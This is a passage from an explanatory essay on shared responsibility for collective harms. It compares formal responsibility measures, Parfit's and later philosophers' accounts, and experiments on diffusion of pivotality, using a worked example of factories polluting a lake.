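Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, objects to this dependence on other people's options. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a full dose, and he dies. According to the NESS test and the modified definition, Jane is not a cause of his death. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, the modified definition makes Jane part of a cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on what Julie could have done, and prefers to ask whether each person made a causal contribution. That question suits pollution better, since Jane's poison was in Bob's body just as company B's waste was in the river. It also means that a small polluter is not treated as irrelevant just because a larger one could have done the damage alone.

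### Turning causes into numbers

Chockler and Halpern define an act's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act necessary. An act that is not a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is already necessary and gets 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became necessary, so each vote gets 1/6.

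On the seventeen-factory shore, k is 0 and each owner's degree of responsibility is 1. On the twenty-factory shore, k is 3 because three other owners would have to stop before a given owner's discharge became necessary for the harm, so each owner's degree of responsibility is 1/4. The denominator, 4, is also the smallest number of owners who could have saved the fishery by stopping together.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced for dividing the gains from cooperation, splits a fixed total among the contributors. If the factories discharge one at a time in a random order, and the whole collapse is attributed to whichever one takes the total past 100 tonnes, a factory's Shapley value is its average share over all possible orders. The seventeenth factory always crosses the threshold, and each factory is equally likely to be seventeenth, so each gets 1/17 on the shore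 with 17 factories and 1/20 on the shore with 20. An owner on the second shore who thinks every number of other dischargers is equally likely would also have a 1/20 chance of being necessary for the collapse.

Braham and van Hees build their measure from the NESS test. They count each sufficient set in which an act is necessary as one specific contribution, and add these up to get the act's overall contribution. Dividing that by the total for all contributors gives a version of the Penrose–Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power. Each factory on the twenty-factory shore has 969 of the 19,380 specific contributions, which is again 1/20.

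The two measures that divide a fixed total agree when the factories are the same size, but give different results when sizes differ. Suppose only three plants use the lake, one discharging 60 tonnes and the others 40 tonnes each. The fishery collapses if the large plant and at least one small plant discharge.

| Measure | Each of 17 factories | Each of 20 factories | The 60-tonne plant | Each 40-tonne plant |
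|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/17 | 1/20 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Share of specific contributions | 1/17 | 1/20 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| Share of the tonnage | 1/17 | 1/20 | 3/7 | 2/7 |

The large plant's 3/5 share depends on which version of the NESS test one uses. Under the looser version, which Braham and van Hees use for measurement, the large plant is necessary in all three sufficient sets, including the set of all three plants, while each small plant is necessary in only one. A stricter version, common in the literature, requires every member of a set to be necessary. This rules out the set of all three plants and lowers the large plant's share to 1/2.

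The last row is the method people often use in public debate about climate change. Hiller and Heitzig note that people tend to equate a country's responsibility with its cumulative past emissions. This is easy to calculate and explain, but it doesn't account for thresholds. In the three-plant case, it doesn't show that the large plant alone could have prevented the collapse.

Some philosophers think that disagreements like the one in the table show that there is nothing to measure. *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, a post on the blog Justice Everywhere, argues that if causal contributions had sizes, several equally plausible but conflicting criteria would measure them. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) argues that other things that come in degrees can explain the way people talk about larger and smaller causes. By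 contrast, *Causation comes in degrees* (Demirtas, 2021) argues that much everyday thought relies on a graded notion of causation. The sceptics seem right that the four rows don't all measure a single quantity, but each row can still be the correct answer to a different question.

### Whether seventeen full shares are too many

The degrees of responsibility add up to 17 on the seventeen-factory shore and to 5 on the twenty-factory shore. They don't have to add up to 1, because each one measures how close an act came to deciding the outcome, and many people can have the power to decide it at once. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also use the measure to check whether computer systems can survive failures. A system can't do without a component of degree 1, and it may have many such components.

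The same thing happens with good outcomes. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debater who wins by two judges' votes to one. The debater and the two judges in the majority each made the difference to the result, so there are three full contributions to one victory.

The opposing idea is the share-of-the-total view, on which each person produces only a share of what the group produces. Carter, in *Dilemmas*, gives the example of two friends who together save a hundred lives and each get credit for fifty. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues against this view with a series of rescue missions. In the first, a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and four people can raise them by standing on a platform. One of the four could instead save ten other people single-handedly,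 and a fifth person would then take the empty place. On the share-of-the-total view, the rescuer gets credit for twenty-five lives by joining and ten by leaving, and so should join. But if the rescuer joins, only a hundred people are saved instead of a hundred and ten.

In the case with no fifth person and fifty others to save, the same view wrongly implied that the rescuer should leave. It therefore errs in both directions, giving credit for lives that someone else would have saved and only partial credit for lives that nobody could have saved without this rescuer.

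The Shapley value would mislead an owner in the same way. Suppose an owner on the seventeen-factory shore knows the other sixteen will discharge. Treating their own waste would cost $100,000 and prevent the whole $1 million loss. But the owner's Shapley value is one seventeenth of that loss, about $59,000, so an owner who relied on it would conclude that treatment isn't worth the money.

Shares that add up to one are still useful for dividing compensation. If each of the seventeen owners paid for the whole loss, the town would receive $17 million for a fishery worth $1 million. Each owner can be fully responsible, in the sense that they could have prevented the collapse, and still owe only part of the compensation. How large a part is a separate question, which courts answer in several ways.

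### Recruiting accomplices

A more serious weakness of degree of responsibility is that it falls as more people join in. If an eighteenth factory opens on the seventeen-factory shore, each owner's number falls from 1 to 1/2. With a hundred factories it would be 1/84, even though the original seventeen have not changed what they do and the lake is dirtier. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman wrote "Just invite a few more friends to participate" in 1985 to mock the excuse that each person is less responsible when more people take part.

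In *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024) give the example of companies that each dump ten units of chemicals into a river, when ten are enough to wipe out a species of fish. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each company a responsibility of 1/2 if there are two companies and 1/3 if there are three. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs object that one company's responsibility should not fall because another did the same thing. They follow the philosopher Alex Kaiserman in rejecting what he calls the "pie fallacy", the idea that every outcome carries a fixed amount of responsibility to be divided up. They suggest that people feel otherwise because behaviour seems more normal when many share it. That might partly excuse a polluter without reducing its contribution.

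They also object that the formula doesn't account for how much each company dumped. If one company dumps nine units and another dumps one, and both acts are necessary, both companies get a score of 1, though the first seems more responsible. Chockler and Halpern themselves raise a similar worry with an example in which one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. Chockler and Halpern give each person 1/2, but both acts are necessary, so by their own definition each should get 1.

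Their proposed repair gives each act a weight and divides it by the sum of that weight and the weights of the other acts that would have to change. This doesn't help with the porch, because no other act has to change and both people still get 1. It does work if the porch can bear less than 100 pounds, so that either load alone would have broken it. The two people then get 0.9 and 0.1.

Halpern calls the 1/(k + 1) formula "naive" and mentions alternatives. One of them, 1/2ᵏ, would give each of the twenty owners 1/8 instead of 1/4, which makes the problem of accomplices worse.

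Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs conclude that a measure of contribution should track how close an act comes to being sufficient for the harm, rather than how close it comes to being necessary. A simple version for the lake would divide a factory's 6 tonnes by the 100 needed for a collapse. Each owner's share would be 6% whether there were seventeen factories or a hundred, so owners could no longer lower their shares by bringing in more factories. But an owner could still lower the number by splitting the factory into six companies that discharge a tonne each. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs accept something like this, since they think a company that dumps five of the ten units needed is less responsible than one that dumps all ten.

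A philosophy page from Indiana University argues that people who knowingly act together to cause a harm are each fully responsible for it, because each relies on the others much as a lone killer relies on the mechanism of a gun. Its example is Shirley Jackson's story "The Lottery", in which about 300 villagers stone a neighbour to death. If each villager bore only 1/300 of the blame, nobody would be responsible for a murder. By the same reasoning, if a killer recruited a million helpers to each drop one grain of sand into the pit where the victim lies, hardly anyone would be to blame.

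This argument is convincing for the villagers and for two assassins who agree to fire together, but less so for twenty factory owners who have no agreement with each other. It depends on what the participants know and intend, and none of the causal measures includes either.

### Groups in which nobody could have prevented the harm

Recent work in computer science often uses a stricter idea of responsibility. A member of a group is responsible for an outcome only if that member had a way to prevent it, whatever the others did. If no member is responsible in this sense, the outcome falls into a responsibility gap. On the seventeen-factory shore, any owner could have guaranteed the fishery's survival by stopping, because the other sixteen could discharge only 96 tonnes in total. On the twenty-factory shore, no owner could have guaranteed it, so the collapse falls into the gap.

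The order in which people decide can affect who is responsible. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) gives an example in which three dancers choose costumes, and the wrong combination of colours disqualifies the team. If Ann chooses first, Bob second and Charles third, Bob can always prevent disqualification by matching Ann. That closes the responsibility gap, but it can leave more than one dancer responsible, which the paper calls diffusion of responsibility. If Bob and Charles choose before Ann, she alone is responsible for any disqualification. Changing the order would not close the gap for the twenty owners, because if all of them discharge in turn, no single owner could at any point have guaranteed the fishery's survival by stopping.

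Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, prove that when group members can see all earlier choices, a procedure leaves no responsibility gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", in which the group in effect picks one member to make the decision alone. Their *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) shows that a two-member group can avoid diffusion only if one member decides everything, and that in larger groups any procedure that avoids it is an elected dictatorship.

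For the lake, this would mean letting one person set the total discharge. The results are a reason to do that, but they don't show that the twenty owners bear no responsibility. The results follow from a definition of responsibility that requires the power to guarantee a good outcome, and by the NESS test all twenty owners still caused the collapse.

### Knowledge, intention and fault

Degree of responsibility is calculated as if all the facts were known. To allow for ignorance, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is a person's expected degree of responsibility across the situations they think possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

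On the twenty-factory shore, this average differs greatly from expected harm. If each of the other nineteen owners discharges with probability 0.99, an owner has only a 0.08% chance of being necessary for the collapse. The owner's degree of blame is still about 0.27, because the most likely result is a collapse in which each of the twenty owners has a degree of responsibility of 1/4. The degree of blame is about 0.43 if that probability is 0.85 and about 0.002 if it is 0.5. An owner who is nearly certain that the fishery is doomed is therefore still partly to blame for discharging, although the 0.27 doesn't show that stopping would do any good.

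Hiller and Heitzig go further and exclude most estimates of what other people will do. They measure how much an act raised the probability of the harm, but don't let a soldier in a firing squad argue that someone else would probably have shot. Braham and van Hees reject probability-raising as a test of causation, citing an example from the philosopher David Lewis. Terrorists plant bombs on two planes, only one bomb explodes, and a newspaper reports an airline bomb disaster. The unexploded bomb made that headline more likely but did not cause it.

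The degree of blame also depends on whose knowledge is considered, and when. A doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure has degree of blame 0 for a patient's death. If the doctor should have known this and checked the patient's blood pressure, the degree of blame is much higher.

Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, treat knowledge that an act will or could lead to the harm as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. Degree of blame leaves out intention, so an owner who discharges waste to ruin the fishery gets the same degree of blame as one who only wants to save money, if they know the same facts. Chockler and Halpern say that representing intention would take a more detailed model of people's motives and preferences. They also leave out the alternatives a person had, which matter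 for deciding fault. An owner who could have treated the waste for $20,000 gets the same degree of blame as one who could have stopped only by closing the factory and dismissing all its workers.

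## Judging people by what their group does

None of the twenty factory owners on the shore can save the fishery by stopping alone, but their combined discharges destroy it. Many people respond by judging each owner as a member of the group that did the damage. They then have to explain who belongs to the group, and why belonging matters if a member's own act changes nothing.

### Parfit's group principle

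Parfit defended such a principle in *Reasons and Persons*. He proposed that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. In the case of the two people who shoot the same victim, neither shot leaves him worse off, given the other, but he would have lived if neither had fired. The two shots together harm him, so on this principle each may be wrong.

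Parfit's Harmless Torturers case raises the same issue with effects too small to notice. In the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers inflicted severe pain on one victim by turning a switch a thousand times, though the victim could not feel the difference any single turn made. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. After all the torturers have pressed, the victims suffer as badly as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

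Parfit gave two explanations of why the torturers still act wrongly. The first was his view that pain can worsen unnoticed, so each torturer inflicts a thousand tiny harms that add up to a large one. The second was that each torturer acts wrongly as a member of a group that inflicts great suffering. Parfit preferred the first even in 1984, but he offered the second to readers who could not accept that pain can worsen unnoticed.

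### Who belongs to the group

Suppose Fred Astaire is dancing in the distance while the two assassins fire. The victim would have lived if all three had acted differently, so Astaire seems to belong to a group that killed someone. As Gunnemyr explains in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (2021), Parfit avoided this result by counting only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Here, that group contains only the two assassins.

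This works for the assassins because both of them had to hold back. On the twenty-factory shore, four owners had to stop and any four would have been enough, so 4,845 groups tie for smallest. Each owner belongs to 969 of these groups and can reply that any of the other 3,876 could have prevented the harm instead. Gunnemyr makes the same objection with Björnsson's three boat painters, where any two could have saved the fish. The Harmless Torturers are a harder case because they have no smallest group. If one torturer makes no difference, then any group whose restraint would have spared the victims could lose a member and still spare them.

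Parfit could have counted everyone who belongs to at least one of the tied groups, which would include all twenty owners. But looking for the smallest group also gives a bad result when contributors differ in size. If one plant discharges 60 tonnes and two others discharge 40 each, the large plant could have saved the fishery on its own, so it is the smallest group. The two small plants then escape responsibility, even though the large plant's 60 tonnes would have done no damage without them.

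Gunnemyr also reports a more basic objection from the philosopher Björn Petersson. Whether the set of twenty discharges harmed the fishery depends on what would have happened if that set had not existed. A set no longer exists if any member is missing, so the nearest alternative is a year in which nineteen factories discharge 114 tonnes and the fishery still collapses. On this comparison, even the twenty discharges together make no difference. A defender of the principle can instead compare the actual year with one in which all twenty factories stop, but needs a reason for choosing that comparison and for leaving the dancer out of it.

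### Parfit's change of mind

Parfit withdrew the group principle in *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft. The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of rightness. An act is objectively right if the agent ought to do it given all the relevant facts, and subjectively right if the agent ought to do it given what there is reason to believe at the time. In one example, floodwater has trapped ten miners together in either shaft A or shaft B, with equal probability. Closing one gate saves all ten if they are in A and none if they are in B, and closing a second gate does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine wherever they are. The rescuers ought to close the third gate, although they know it is not the objectively right choice.

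Parfit now held that, in the objective sense, the two assassins acted wrongly together but neither acted wrongly individually, because neither shot made things worse. In 1984 he had mistakenly inferred that each acted wrongly from the fact that they did so together. That inference fails in the same way as inferring "each of us is strong" from "we are strong". The claim about the pair also doesn't imply that anyone is to blame, because only individuals can deserve blame, and they deserve it for acts that are wrong in the subjective sense.

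Blame therefore depends on what each man had reason to believe. If the two shots coincided by chance, each man thought he was killing someone, and Parfit would see no injustice in punishing both as severely as a successful murderer. If they agreed beforehand to fire together, each acted wrongly by agreeing, because that made the other more likely to fire. In the hardest version, the men have no agreement, but each is certain that the other will fire. Neither then intends to shorten the victim's life, so Parfit turns to their motives. They may have been obeying orders, or each may have wanted to shield the other from having killed alone. Such motives may deserve blame, depending on the details.

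### Slopes, flat valleys and lower peaks

Parfit compares these situations to positions on a contour map, where higher ground means a better outcome. Suppose two owners share a lake with a fishery worth $1 million, and both are discharging. The tables below show the total gain, in thousands of dollars, from each combination of choices. An owner acting alone can move only along a row or down a column, and moving diagonally takes both owners.

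On a slope, each owner who stops improves the outcome, here by saving half the fishery:

| | Second owner discharges | Second owner stops |
|---|---|---|
| First owner discharges | 0 | 500 |
| First owner stops | 500 | 1,000 |

In a flat valley, one owner's stopping makes no difference, because the fishery survives only if both stop:

| | Second owner discharges | Second owner stops |
|---|---|---|
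| First owner discharges | 0 | 0 |
| First owner stops | 0 | 1,000 |

On a lower peak, an owner who stops alone makes things worse. The fishery again needs both owners to stop, but each must now pay $20,000 to treat the waste:

| | Second owner discharges | Second owner stops |
|---|---|---|
| First owner discharges | 0 | −20 |
| First owner stops | −20 | 960 |

An owner who discharges on a slope acts objectively wrongly. In a flat valley, neither owner acts objectively wrongly by discharging, but stopping cannot do harm and might do good, so an owner who sees any chance that the other will stop ought to stop too. On a lower peak, each owner needs to predict what the other will do.

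The seventeen owners are on a slope, since any one of them could save $1 million by spending $20,000. The twenty owners would be in a flat valley if treatment were free, but because it costs $20,000, they are on a lower peak. One of the twenty who has good reason to be sure that the rest will discharge therefore does nothing wrong in either sense, which agrees with the calculation of expected harm.

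Parfit thinks people can usually leave a lower peak if one way of doing so stands out. Suppose two rescuers who cannot communicate must both pick the same plan from three, which would save nine, ten and ten lives. The sensible choice is the plan that saves nine, because nothing distinguishes the two that save ten. But the twenty owners do best if exactly four treat their waste, and nothing singles out which four. They would have to talk to each other, and whether they have a duty to organise is a separate question.

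### The torturer's nephew

Parfit believes that each press in his Harmless Torturers case makes the pain slightly worse. If so, each act is wrong because of its own effects, and the group principle isn't needed to explain why.

The draft supports this with the case of a torturer's innocent nephew, who visits on a holiday when nobody else is working and gets a turn on the machine. His press has the same effect as a press on an ordinary day. Many people think he does nothing wrong, so they must explain the ordinary torturers' guilt by what the group does. Parfit thinks the nephew does act wrongly. Suppose the machine is already half primed when he arrives. The effect on the victims is the same whether other torturers or a flash of lightning primed it, so Parfit cannot see why the difference should matter morally to what the nephew does. Likewise, someone with a pint to give has the same reason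 to pour it into the cart whether the water already there came from other people or from a gutter.

Parfit also compares one person harming one victim with many people each harming many victims slightly. He holds that the acts are equally wrong if the total suffering and its distribution are the same. He calls such cases Glover Pairs, after Jonathan Glover. The torturers' acts are therefore as wrong as before when they switch from one victim each to a thousand victims each. The switch may change how much blame they deserve, since some new recruits might have refused to torture one person face to face.

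He still sees a practical use for thinking about groups. A driver who skips an exhaust repair may take the harm more seriously after remembering that drivers together may be killing people with weak lungs. This role for the group seems right in the torturers' case, provided that pain can worsen imperceptibly. The case of the twenty owners is harder, because on Parfit's revised view none of them is at fault once discharging has become a settled practice that everyone can predict.

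### Intentions and constraints

The philosopher Victor Tadros proposes instead that intentions decide such cases. This fits the assassins, who each intend the victim to die. It fits pollution less well, because the twenty owners want to save money and need not want the fish dead. Gunnemyr makes a similar point about climate change, which is a by-product of people travelling to work and growing rice. If intentions decided the matter, one owner who hated the local anglers could be acting wrongly while nineteen indifferent owners were not, even though all twenty discharge the same waste.

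Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland propose a constraint on overdetermining harm. Such a constraint limits what people may do even when breaking it makes the outcome no worse. It would count against all twenty discharges whatever the owners intended, which matches what many people believe about the case. But applying it requires a test for telling who overdetermines a harm from who is merely nearby, so the question of who belongs to the group arises again. It also requires a judgment about how much weight the constraint has, and so how much an owner facing a $20,000 bill must sacrifice when the fish will die anyway.

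### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky agrees that one contribution may make no difference, but denies that this makes it useless. A person can still help to bring the outcome about. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out Nefsky's account as two conditions, both of which must hold when the person acts:

1. The outcome may fail to occur, at least partly because too few people act in this way.
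2. The outcome may occur, at least partly because enough people act in this way.

In Drops of Water, both conditions hold only until the cart is full. Asker describes passengers bailing out a ship that is taking on water, whose infallible pumps will start automatically just in time to save it. If the passengers bail fast enough, their buckets are part of what saves the ship, but no bucket helps in Nefsky's sense, because the ship was never going to sink.

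The same account gives people a reason not to help cause a harm. In January, when the year's total is not yet settled, each of the twenty owners has a reason not to discharge. Nefsky thinks this reason is stronger if the harm is more serious or the contribution is larger and, more tentatively, if the chance of the harm is closer to 50%.

Asker turns Nefsky's criticisms of rival theories against this account. One criticism was that expected harm may give people reasons too weak to outweigh a small pleasure. But the end of factory farming may depend mostly on laws and new foods, and too few shoppers may change their habits in time. A shopper who refuses one chicken then has a small chance of making a small causal contribution, so the reason to refuse could be just as weak. Not knowing the odds doesn't obviously strengthen that reason, since a person needs some evidence that an act could help.

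Another difficulty is what counts as acting "in this way". If the relevant act is pouring in a full pint, someone who pours in nine-tenths of a pint has not done it. If the act is pouring in any amount of water, a single drop counts, even though ten thousand people giving a drop each would relieve nobody. Asker accepts that the problem shrinks if the reason to give grows stronger with the size of the gift. This may be enough for pollution, where we would expect the reason not to pollute to grow roughly with the tonnage.

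Gunnemyr shows that describing the act more or less specifically does not solve the problem. "Pouring in one's pint" is too broad, because it includes pouring in a pint of sand. "Driving a steam car" is too narrow, because there will never be enough steam cars to change the climate, yet the owner of a coal-burning one has the same reason to leave it at home as any other driver. The right description picks out the acts that contribute, so Nefsky first needs an account of what contributing is.

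### Making an outcome more secure

Gunnemyr developed such an account with Caroline Touborg. In their example, two engineers at a nuclear plant each press a button that shuts down a failing reactor. Either button would be enough, so neither press is necessary. But if either engineer did nothing, there would be only one press preventing a disaster instead of two. Each engineer therefore makes the safe shutdown more secure.

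Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022), in *Reasons for action*, define the security of an outcome that occurs as the distance from the actual situation to the nearest relevant possibility in which it does not occur. If an outcome does not occur, its security is negative, and becomes more negative the further away the nearest relevant possibility in which it does occur is. The relevant possibilities include every combination of choices open to the people involved, with other facts normally held fixed. A person has an outcome-related reason to take one available action rather than another if it makes some better outcome more secure and some worse alternative less secure.

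For the lake, the distance from safety can be measured by counting the owners who would have to stop discharging to save the fishery. That number is four when all twenty discharge, and three if one has already stopped. Each discharge therefore adds one to the count, which gives each owner a reason not to discharge. Chockler and Halpern use the same count of four to give each owner a degree of responsibility of 1/4. That degree falls as more factories open, but the reason not to discharge remains however many there are. With a hundred factories, each discharge raises the number who would have to stop from 83 to 84.

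Gunnemyr and Touborg defend this result with a principle of moral harmony. If a bad outcome occurs and a different pattern of choices would have produced the best one, at least one person must have failed to act on an objective reason. The twenty owners are in identical positions, so if one of them failed, they all did. Parfit rejects this requirement in his 1988 draft. He argues that a theory is not defective merely because a group can do badly even when every member follows it.

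Their account also avoids a mistake they find in Nefsky's. Two contestants on opposite sides of a wall win a million dollars each if both raise a hand or both keep their hands down. Both raise a hand and win. One contestant could have kept a hand down, and in other circumstances this would have helped, so on Nefsky's account there was a reason to do it, even though it would have lost them both the money.

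The security account's weakness is that it treats other people's choices as open even when everyone knows what they will be. According to PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, Frank Hindriks objects that a principle of obligation built on the account is too flexible and goes wrong when people are robustly unwilling to act. Knowing that three other owners could treat their waste is of little use to an owner who knows that no one else will. Replying to a related view, Gunnemyr and Touborg argue that if unwillingness cancelled people's reasons, three stubborn boat owners could ruin a lake without any of them having failed to act on a reason. This is persuasive as an explanation, after the fact, of what went wrong, but it is less useful to an owner deciding whether to spend $20,000, because Gunnemyr and Touborg leave open how strong the reason is. *Difference-Making Under Metaphysical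 Indeterminacy* extends the approach to harms with no sharp threshold.

### Taking part

Kutz bases responsibility on participation. His main example is the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which about eight thousand aircrew took part. The firestorm would have happened without any single one of them, so each could truthfully tell the survivors that he had not made them worse off. Kutz holds each accountable anyway, because each had a participatory intention, meaning he intended to do his part in something the group did together. He does not claim that each is as accountable as the people who planned the raid.

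The twenty owners have no joint plan, and neither do most people who pollute. Kutz tries to cover such cases by pointing to a shared way of life. Drivers whose car air conditioners damage the ozone layer, for example, all depend on cheap fuel and public subsidies for motoring. Gunnemyr objects that this picks out the wrong people. A driver who has bought a harmless coolant shares the way of life but does no damage, while a hermit who burns coal for fun adds to climate change without sharing anyone's way of life. Brian Lawson's amendment, which holds people accountable if they knowingly contribute to a harm, deals with both cases. But it works only if a single driver contributes, and the inefficacy objection is that a single driver does not.

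Nefsky argues that theories of this kind face a dilemma. Someone with a pint of water may ask why they should give it up if it won't help. One answer is that they would be doing their part in relieving the men's thirst, but that is true only if the pint does help, which is the point in dispute. She calls this the superfluity problem. The disconnect problem arises if doing one's part means only expressing concern. A supportive banner would then do as well as a pint, and the theory would no longer explain why anyone should give water.

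Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren tried to avoid the dilemma with a weaker test that ignores intentions. Under this test, a person takes part in causing an outcome if their act adds to the underlying quantity and that quantity causes the outcome because enough other people add to it too. Every owner who discharges waste therefore counts as taking part in the collapse.

Nefsky answers with an example about a vending machine. Two starving hikers find a machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. Of three passers-by, one has a $5 note, one has a $10 note and one has a quarter. The two notes buy three bars. Adding the quarter raises the total to $15.25, which still buys only three, and the quarter wouldn't buy an extra bar if only one of the notes went in either. But because it adds to the underlying quantity, Wieland and van Oeveren's test implies that the third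 person has a moral reason to insert it. Nefsky finds this implausible. She finds it just as implausible that a rescuer who gets into a canal to reach a drowning man joins the villains who are flooding it, merely because the rescuer's body raises the water by an imperceptible and harmless amount.

The test also ignores how much each person contributes. A single drop adds to the water in the cart, so someone could keep the rest of the pint and still take part. Wieland later let the strength of the reason to act vary, but with the probability that the group will cause the outcome rather than the size of the contribution. As Nefsky notes, this makes the reason strongest when the outcome is inevitable. She thinks people have more reason to act while the outcome is still undecided.

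The best reply is probably to be stricter about what counts as adding. Gunnemyr holds that the quarter is not even part of the cause of the hikers' meal. The NESS test supports this, because no combination of the passers-by's money can buy a bar only if the quarter is included. Each of the twenty factories, by contrast, passes the test. Nefsky could fairly answer that taking part would then depend on what an act can bring about, as she said it must. Conceding this matters little if the question is who shares responsibility for a collapse that has already happened.

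Under the stricter test, whether a very small discharge counts as a cause depends on how many other very small discharges there are. Suppose a workshop on the twenty-factory shore discharges 60 kilograms. Sixteen factories discharge 96 tonnes and seventeen discharge 102, so 60 kilograms cannot push any combination of factories' waste over 100 tonnes. The workshop is in the same position as the quarter. But sixty-seven such workshops together discharge 4.02 tonnes, just enough to push sixteen factories' waste over 100 tonnes, and then all sixty-seven are causes.

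### The two shores compared

The accounts give these verdicts on an owner who discharges when everyone else does too:

| Account | Seventeen factories | Twenty factories |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's group principle, 1984 | Wrong, because the act itself does harm | May be wrong, but the smallest group has no definite members |
| Parfit, 1988 | Objectively wrong | Wrong only as a group; blame depends on what the owner had reason to believe |
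| Nefsky on helping | A reason not to discharge | A reason not to discharge while the outcome is open |
| Gunnemyr and Touborg | A reason not to discharge | A reason not to discharge, of unstated strength |
| Kutz | Accountable as a participant only if there is a joint project | The same |
| Wieland and van Oeveren | Takes part in the harm | Takes part in the harm |

The accounts differ most on the twenty-factory shore, where Tadros's appeal to intentions and Barry and Øverland's constraint also apply. Parfit's later view excuses an owner who has no bad motive and has good reason to be certain that the others will discharge. The security account still gives that owner a reason to stop, because three others could stop too. Nefsky's account does too, if their stopping counts as a real possibility. None of the three accounts shows that the reason is strong enough to justify a cost of $20,000.

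The accounts disagree along different lines about the owner with one last tank to empty in December. By then the fishery is gone, so emptying the tank can neither help destroy it nor make its destruction more secure, and neither Nefsky's account nor Gunnemyr and Touborg's gives the owner a reason to hold back. By Wieland and van Oeveren's original test, the owner still takes part because the tank adds to the waste in the lake. Nefsky allows that there may be other reasons not to associate oneself with a harm that nobody can now prevent.

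## How people behave and assign blame when responsibility is shared

An owner of one of the twenty factories on the shore can say that stopping would save nothing. Economists have tested how readily people act on that excuse when the harm is real, and psychologists have asked observers how much it reduces the blame.

### Eight people and eight mice

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. Everyone first watched a video of mice being gassed. The experiment had 124 people decide alone, each about one mouse, and put the other 128 in sixteen groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Group members chose simultaneously and could not talk. Each member who chose to kill received €10 whatever the others did, but a single such choice killed all eight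 of the group's mice.

| | Deciding alone | Deciding in groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| People | 124 | 128 |
| Share choosing to kill | 46.0% | 58.6% |
| Mice killed | 57 of 124 | 128 of 128 |

The difference in choices is 12.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 25 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The comparison may understate the effect, because group members risked eight mice rather than one. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died otherwise, but the subjects learned this only afterwards.

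Most of the extra deaths came from the rule that the mice were spared only if all eight group members refused to kill, rather than from the change in behaviour. If members had independently chosen to kill at the same 46% rate as people deciding alone, all eight would have refused in only about 0.7% of groups, and nearly every mouse would still have died. If the mice had died only when all eight members agreed to kill, then at the same 46% rate they would have died in about one group in 500.

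### What the group members believed

A group member's choice to kill was necessary for the deaths only if the other seven all chose to spare the mice. After the members had chosen, Falk and colleagues asked each of them how likely that was. Half put the chance at 10% or less, and those who put it higher were less willing to kill. The true chance, given how people chose, was about 0.2%.

The researchers explain the pattern with a model much like Kagan's calculation. Let c be how bad a person thinks the eight deaths are, measured in multiples of €10, and let p be the chance that all seven others refuse. Refusing costs €10 and saves the mice with probability p, so someone who cares only about results takes the money if c is no more than 1/p. If that person thinks the deaths are as bad as losing €40, they refuse only if p is above 25%. At the true value of p, they would refuse only if the deaths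 seemed worse than losing nearly €5,000.

The average subject thought the deaths of eight mice were about as bad as losing €71, according to the model's estimates, but the groups killed all their mice for €10 a person. Not everyone decided based on results, though, since 17.9% of those who were certain that their own choice could not save the mice still refused the money.

If we judge by expected harm, most people who took the money had a good excuse, because refusing would have saved about a sixtieth of a mouse on average. Kutz could reply that they were still accountable if they had taken part in something the group did together. The experiment can't settle that disagreement, because the number of people who act on an excuse is no evidence that the excuse is sound.

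It is also hard to tell from these answers whether beliefs drove the choices. People who would spare a mouse may simply expect others to be like them. A second experiment provides better evidence.

### Repeating the choice

In this version, 481 people chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of the 121 who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money. Another 120 decided in groups of eight, where the group's €120 donation was cancelled if even one member kept the money. Of these 120 people, 58.3% kept it, and all fifteen groups lost their donation.

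Falk and colleagues then announced a surprise second round. The groups had just learned that their donations were lost, and the share of members keeping the money rose to 70.8%. The share hardly changed among people deciding alone. People who put their chance of being necessary ten points lower were about four points more likely to keep the money. The researchers also asked 87 uninvolved people to estimate that chance. Their answers were similar to the group members', so the members do not seem to have adjusted their beliefs to excuse themselves. If anything, the members overestimated their influence, and more accurate beliefs would probably have made them more selfish.

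The remaining 240 people chose in turn and could see what earlier members of their group had done. In the first round, 153 of them chose after someone had already cancelled the donation, which put them in the position of the owner with one last tank to empty in December. Of those 153, 145 kept the money. Only two of the thirty groups saved their donation. Among people who went first, 43% kept the money in the first round and 77% in the second.

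### Markets and the replacement excuse

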